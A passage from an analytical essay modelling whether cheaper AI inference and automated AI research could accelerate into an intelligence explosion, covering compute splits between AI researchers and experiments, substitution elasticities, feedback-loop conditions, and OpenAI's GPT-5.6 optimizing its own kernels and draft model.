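| 0.87 | 2.07 times | 12% | 5.6 times |
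| 1 | 2.51 times | 20% | No limit |
| 2 | 20.8 times | 96% | No limit |

With σ = 2, the lab moves nearly all its chips to researchers and leaves experiments with a twentieth of what they had.

In this example, experiments were the limit from the start. At the original split, 1% more experiment compute raised output by 0.8%, compared with 0.2% for 1% more researchers. After the fall in inference cost, with σ = 0.5, the same increases raised output by 0.98% and 0.02%. Cheaper inference tightens the existing limit and removes it only if σ is 1 or more.

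The gains from small savings don't depend much on σ. Halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher raises output by 11% if σ is 0 and by 20% if σ is 2. The large differences in the table appear only after several halvings, which could take years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science benchmark by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about four years. The estimate's 90% interval gives a range of two and a half to eleven years.

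### How GPT-5.6 cut its own running costs

In July 2026, OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its own inference cheaper. Working as a coding agent, the model looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It also rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. These changes and the model's other work on kernels cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

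GPT-5.6 Sol also improved the small draft model that it uses for speculative decoding. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features, then launched the training run and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. Token-generation efficiency rose by more than 15%. OpenAI gave no figures for the savings from spreading requests more evenly across chips or from choosing separate settings for each kind of workload.

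A 20% lower cost lets the same chips do 1.25 times as much work. If the 15% came on top of that, k would be about 1.44. A lab that uses 20% of its research chips to run AI researchers would then get 7% to 9% more research for any σ between 0.5 and 2. OpenAI's share was probably one or a few percent. At a best share of 2% and σ = 1, the gain would be only 0.7%.

The chips saved on serving customers could help research more. Suppose customers and R&D each use half of a lab's chips. With k at 1.44, the lab could serve the same customers with 35% of its chips, which would give R&D 30% more chips, enough for 30% more researchers and 30% more experiments. But during the 2026 shortage, additional customers may have taken most of the freed chips.

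Some savings affect too few chips to matter for research. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* relays a report that OpenAI engineers more than halved inference costs for visitors without an account. A few hundred Nvidia GPUs were then enough to serve them, out of a fleet equivalent to more than a million H100s.

### Quick checks and low ceilings

An agent can test a new kernel without training a model, by running it beside the old one, comparing the results and timing both. Kernels can still contain subtle numerical errors, and OpenAI invested in checking tools such as FpSan to catch them.

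Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up this kind of work more than the design of new architectures, which is expensive to verify. OpenAI's internal tests are consistent with this. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for writing kernels rose from 29% to 61%, while the score for post-training another model rose from 39% to 50%. The two tests have no common scale, so the comparison is only suggestive.

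Inference optimization can also reach a limit. A kernel that already achieves 50% of the best possible efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. The benchmark runs that Epoch AI studied reached about 30% of the theoretical memory bandwidth, so better use of bandwidth could make them at most roughly three times faster.

Gains also hit a ceiling when AI improves only one part of a process. Suppose inference has two steps that each take half the chip time, and AI makes one of them ten times faster. The total time falls to 55% of what it was, so the chips can do 1.8 times as much work. Even if that step took no time at all, they could do only twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues expect such ceilings to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

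A lab can get past these ceilings by training a model that does the same work with less compute. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, matched GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. But finding better training methods takes experiments, so the larger savings in inference still depend partly on compute for experiments.

### Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The hundredfold example assumes that each experiment still needs as much compute as before. Davidson challenged this assumption in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson argued that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only because it is used to run them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips.

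Let experiments become j times cheaper while researchers become k times cheaper. Output then rises by a factor of:

[s × k<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − s) × j<sup>σ−1</sup>]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

If j and k are equal, output rises by that same factor, whatever σ is, and the best split of compute doesn't change. A hundredfold improvement in both researchers and experiments would give 100 times as much research, compared with 1.49 times for a hundredfold improvement in researchers alone. Progress would speed up by less than the increase in research, because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

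More efficient inference doesn't automatically make experiments more efficient. A better draft model speeds up text generation but not a pretraining run. Reinforcement learning benefits much more, since it involves generating many attempts at each task. If generation took 80% of the compute in such an experiment and then needed 100 times less, the whole experiment would need 4.8 times less compute. More efficient inference would therefore help a lab that does mostly reinforcement learning more than one that mostly tests pretraining methods.

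### Experiments at the scale of the newest models

Davidson's reply fails if useful experiments have to grow with the newest models. Suppose a lab trains its best model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and learns most from experiments 1% as large. Algorithms then become twice as efficient. If the lab spends another 10<sup>26</sup> operations on its next model, that model is better, but an experiment 1% as large still takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the lab can't run any more of them than before.

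The lab could keep its experimental models at their present ability. Each experiment would then take 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the lab could run twice as many. This is the same idea as Greenblatt's suggestion of experimenting near a fixed, smaller frontier. It works as long as the lab can still learn from such models about the ones it wants to build.

There is evidence that labs may learn less from small experiments over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefit of some innovations grows with scale. These innovations can look modest in small models, so a lab may have to use a lot of compute to recognise a major improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper's estimates that pretraining became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier.

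The next table applies those rates for four years to the lab with σ = 0.5 and a starting share of 20%. In every row, researchers become 3.2 times cheaper each year, or about 108 times cheaper in total.

| What happens to experiments | Fall in their cost over four years | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| They must keep up with the newest models | None | 1.5 times |
| They become cheaper at the small-scale rate | 5-fold | 7 times |
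| They become cheaper at the frontier rate | 39-fold | 46 times |

These are illustrations, since the rates come from years when labs' compute and staff were both growing. Much of the frontier rate came from training ever larger models, so a lab with fixed chips might not sustain it. Still, changes in the compute needed for experiments matter far more here than any further fall in the compute needed to run AI researchers.

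Davidson also doubts that experiments close to the size of the largest training runs were ever the limit on algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near their size. If such experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

The argument is weaker for a single leading lab. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, so the number of these large experiments it could run may have fallen only slightly. If so, leading labs could have made steady progress even if progress requires large experiments.

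Better methods may let labs learn more from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. The researchers fitted the laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. They couldn't find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. They found a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256.

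Small models need this much tuning because they are very sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The smallest models train in less than an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 combinations takes less than 256 GPU-hours. Some earlier small experiments may therefore have failed because they were tuned too little, and cheap AI researchers could do the extra tuning.

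Lourie and colleagues also used small models to revisit where to place a language model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a manageable range. The field had taken years to settle this question. One arrangement became better as the models grew, so a series of small experiments can reveal an advantage that a single one would miss.

But a model like Kimi K2.6 has almost 4,000 times as many weights as the largest one in the study, and small errors compound when researchers extrapolate that far. The method also keeps the training data fixed, so it doesn't cover research on better data.

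Labs may also have found mostly large-scale improvements because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further achieves nothing until the lab has more compute. A lab with growing compute has little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as many academic groups already do. It is unknown whether enough such algorithms exist.

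### How high the ceiling is

The gain from cheaper researchers depends heavily on how much weight their labour has at the start. Davidson asked how much faster AI software would improve if a lab had unlimited AI researchers but no more compute, giving cognitive labour and compute equal weight. The table compares the maximum speed-ups in that case with those for a lab whose researchers start with 20% of the chips.

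| σ | Davidson's ceiling, with equal weights | Ceiling with a starting share of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 3.8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 12 times |

The last column would be even lower if it didn't include the gain from giving the researchers' chips to experiments.

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based on thinking through what abundant researchers could do and on conversations with people who work on AI. With equal weights, these judgements suggest a σ between 0.83 and 1. If labour's starting share were 20%, a ceiling of 30 would require a σ of about 0.93. Davidson's weight of one half covers both human and AI labour, but it is still above the 12% to 35% that Kwa used for labour's share.

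If σ is between 0.83 and 1, a hundredfold fall in the cost of running AI researchers would double research output or a little more. The best share of compute for researchers would fall from 20%, but not below about 10%. Experiments would limit the lab more than before, but much less than if σ were 0.5.

The best share of compute for running AI researchers could also recover with time. In other industries, estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms adapt how they work to the inputs they have. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. A lab might move chips to experiments when AI researchers first become cheap to run, then move some back as it learns to use the extra copies. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite limits on compute, software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

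### The inference feedback loop

Cheaper inference gives a lab more AI research labour, which can make inference cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop alongside the more familiar one, in which more capable AI finds better ways to train AI. They track two kinds of efficiency:

- Training efficiency measures how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of training compute.
- Inference efficiency measures how much useful work it gets from a given amount of inference compute. Multiplying it by the number of chips running AI researchers gives effective inference compute.

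Both more capable models and more effective inference compute help to improve both kinds of efficiency. With chips and human staff held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if:

p ÷ u + (m × q) ÷ (u × v) > 1

The first term is the core loop, and the second is the inference loop. The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the percentage by which improvements in training efficiency speed up when existing training efficiency rises by 1% and makes AI more capable.
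- q is the same effect on improvements in inference efficiency.
- m is the percentage by which improvements in training efficiency speed up when effective inference compute rises by 1%.
- u and v measure how strongly diminishing returns slow down training research and inference research. For v, the calculation has already subtracted the help that inference research gets from its own past improvements.

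For example, let p = 0.75, q = 0.8, m = 0.2, u = 1 and v = 0.5. The core loop contributes 0.75 and the inference loop 0.32, for a total of 1.07. Together, the two loops sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The formula applies only when u and v are positive, meaning that neither kind of efficiency can accelerate through its own gains alone.

The acceleration might not last, because m depends on the split between researchers and experiments. At the best split, the elasticity of research effort to AI researchers equals their share of spending. In the hundredfold example with σ = 0.5, that share fell from 20% to 2.4%. If m fell with it, from 0.2 to 0.024, the inference loop would contribute 0.04 and the total would drop to 0.79. The core loop would probably weaken too, since more capable AI helps research mainly by making the AI researchers more effective.

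Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak. They cite METR's finding that agents' gains on the NanoGPT contest levelled off, which they take as a sign that m falls quickly as a lab spends more on inference. If m reached zero, inference could keep getting cheaper at an accelerating rate without the models themselves improving any faster.

This version of the model omits experiment compute and data for simplicity, so a lab can satisfy the model's condition and still be unable to run enough experiments. Newer agents may also keep finding improvements for longer than the ones METR tested, which would make m larger.

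This analysis also leaves out time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines the generation time, how long it takes to go once around a feedback loop. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, so the first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. If this continued, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, speed only doubles every three months once generations reach that minimum.

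Cheaper inference does little to shorten a training run whose steps must happen in order, so experiments can limit the pace of research even when a lab has enough chips to run them all.

Ord also points out that most models of this kind describe a growing supply of AI labour rather than growing intelligence. An efficiency gain lets a lab run more copies of an AI researcher it already has, which may not help with a task that none of them can do.

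### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli built a model around this difference. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Humans do the remaining tasks. The tasks are complements, so a shortage in one holds back the others.

Gains in research output from cheaper inference soon reach a limit if AI capability doesn't improve. With Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, even if running it costs nothing. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold. Better capability also isn't enough without better efficiency, because the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

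For progress to accelerate by itself with fixed chips and staff, both of these ratios must be greater than 1:

efficiency return = g<sub>ν</sub> ÷ g<sub>R</sub>

capability return = g<sub>α</sub> ÷ [(1 − σ) × g<sub>R</sub>]

Here g<sub>ν</sub> is the growth rate of efficiency, g<sub>α</sub> is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, g<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research effort, and σ refers to substitution between research tasks.

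Tadepalli estimated g<sub>ν</sub> at 0.92 and g<sub>R</sub> at 0.86, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so the capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli credited 46% of that growth to software and calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

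Tadepalli then ran 200,000 draws, each time picking every input at random from a range of plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency return was the lower one in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the ranges are based on few studies, and their results are inconsistent. For instance, published estimates of efficiency growth run from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

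The model leaves out experiment compute. Adding experiments as another complement would presumably create a third condition, that the number of useful experiments per chip must also grow faster than research effort. With the pretraining rates from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the return to research effort in useful experiments per chip would be about 0.5 at small scale and 1.07 at the frontier. If useful experiments had to keep up with the newest models, that return would be zero. Efficiency is the more likely of the two limits Tadepalli studied, but experiments could easily be a tighter limit.

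The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for humans. It treats AI that chooses experiments better than any human as only an efficiency gain, although such an AI could make each experiment far more informative.

### What OpenAI's rising share suggests

If σ is below 1 and the only change is that inference gets cheaper, the best share of chips to use for running AI researchers should fall. But at OpenAI, the share of research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. This might seem to be evidence that σ is above 1.

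But lower costs can't plausibly explain the rise. With σ = 2, the ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips grows in proportion to k, so inference would have had to become about 100 times cheaper in six months. Even with σ = 2.58, the highest of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, it would have had to become 18 times cheaper. At a rate of 3.2-fold a year, inference becomes only 1.8 times cheaper in six months. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as better models or staff learning to use agents.

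Better models can raise the share of compute that goes to AI researchers even when σ is well below 1. Human researchers use no chips to think, so each task that moves from a human to an AI adds to the compute used for researcher inference. In Tadepalli's model, suppose σ is 0.5 and the lab has as much AI labour as human labour. When AI can do 1% of research tasks, 1% more AI labour raises research output by only about 0.0001%. When AI can do 10% of them, the same increase raises output by about 0.012%, or about 120 times as much. If AI labour also becomes twice as cheap, the effect of adding 1% more is still 60 times what it was at the start. A lab that set its spending by these values would spend far more on AI researchers even as they got cheaper.

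OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 fits this explanation. During internal testing, OpenAI found that the average active researcher generated more than twice as many tokens a day as at the peak of GPT-5.5's use. It had trained GPT-5.6 to do more work with each token, so researchers must have given it much more to do. But GPT-5.6 was both more capable and cheaper per task, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

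The effect of capability should fade as fewer tasks are left for AI to take over from humans. If σ is below 1, further falls in the cost of inference would then again reduce the best share of compute for AI researchers. The share at a lab like OpenAI could therefore rise for years and then fall, without any change in how well researchers can replace experiments.
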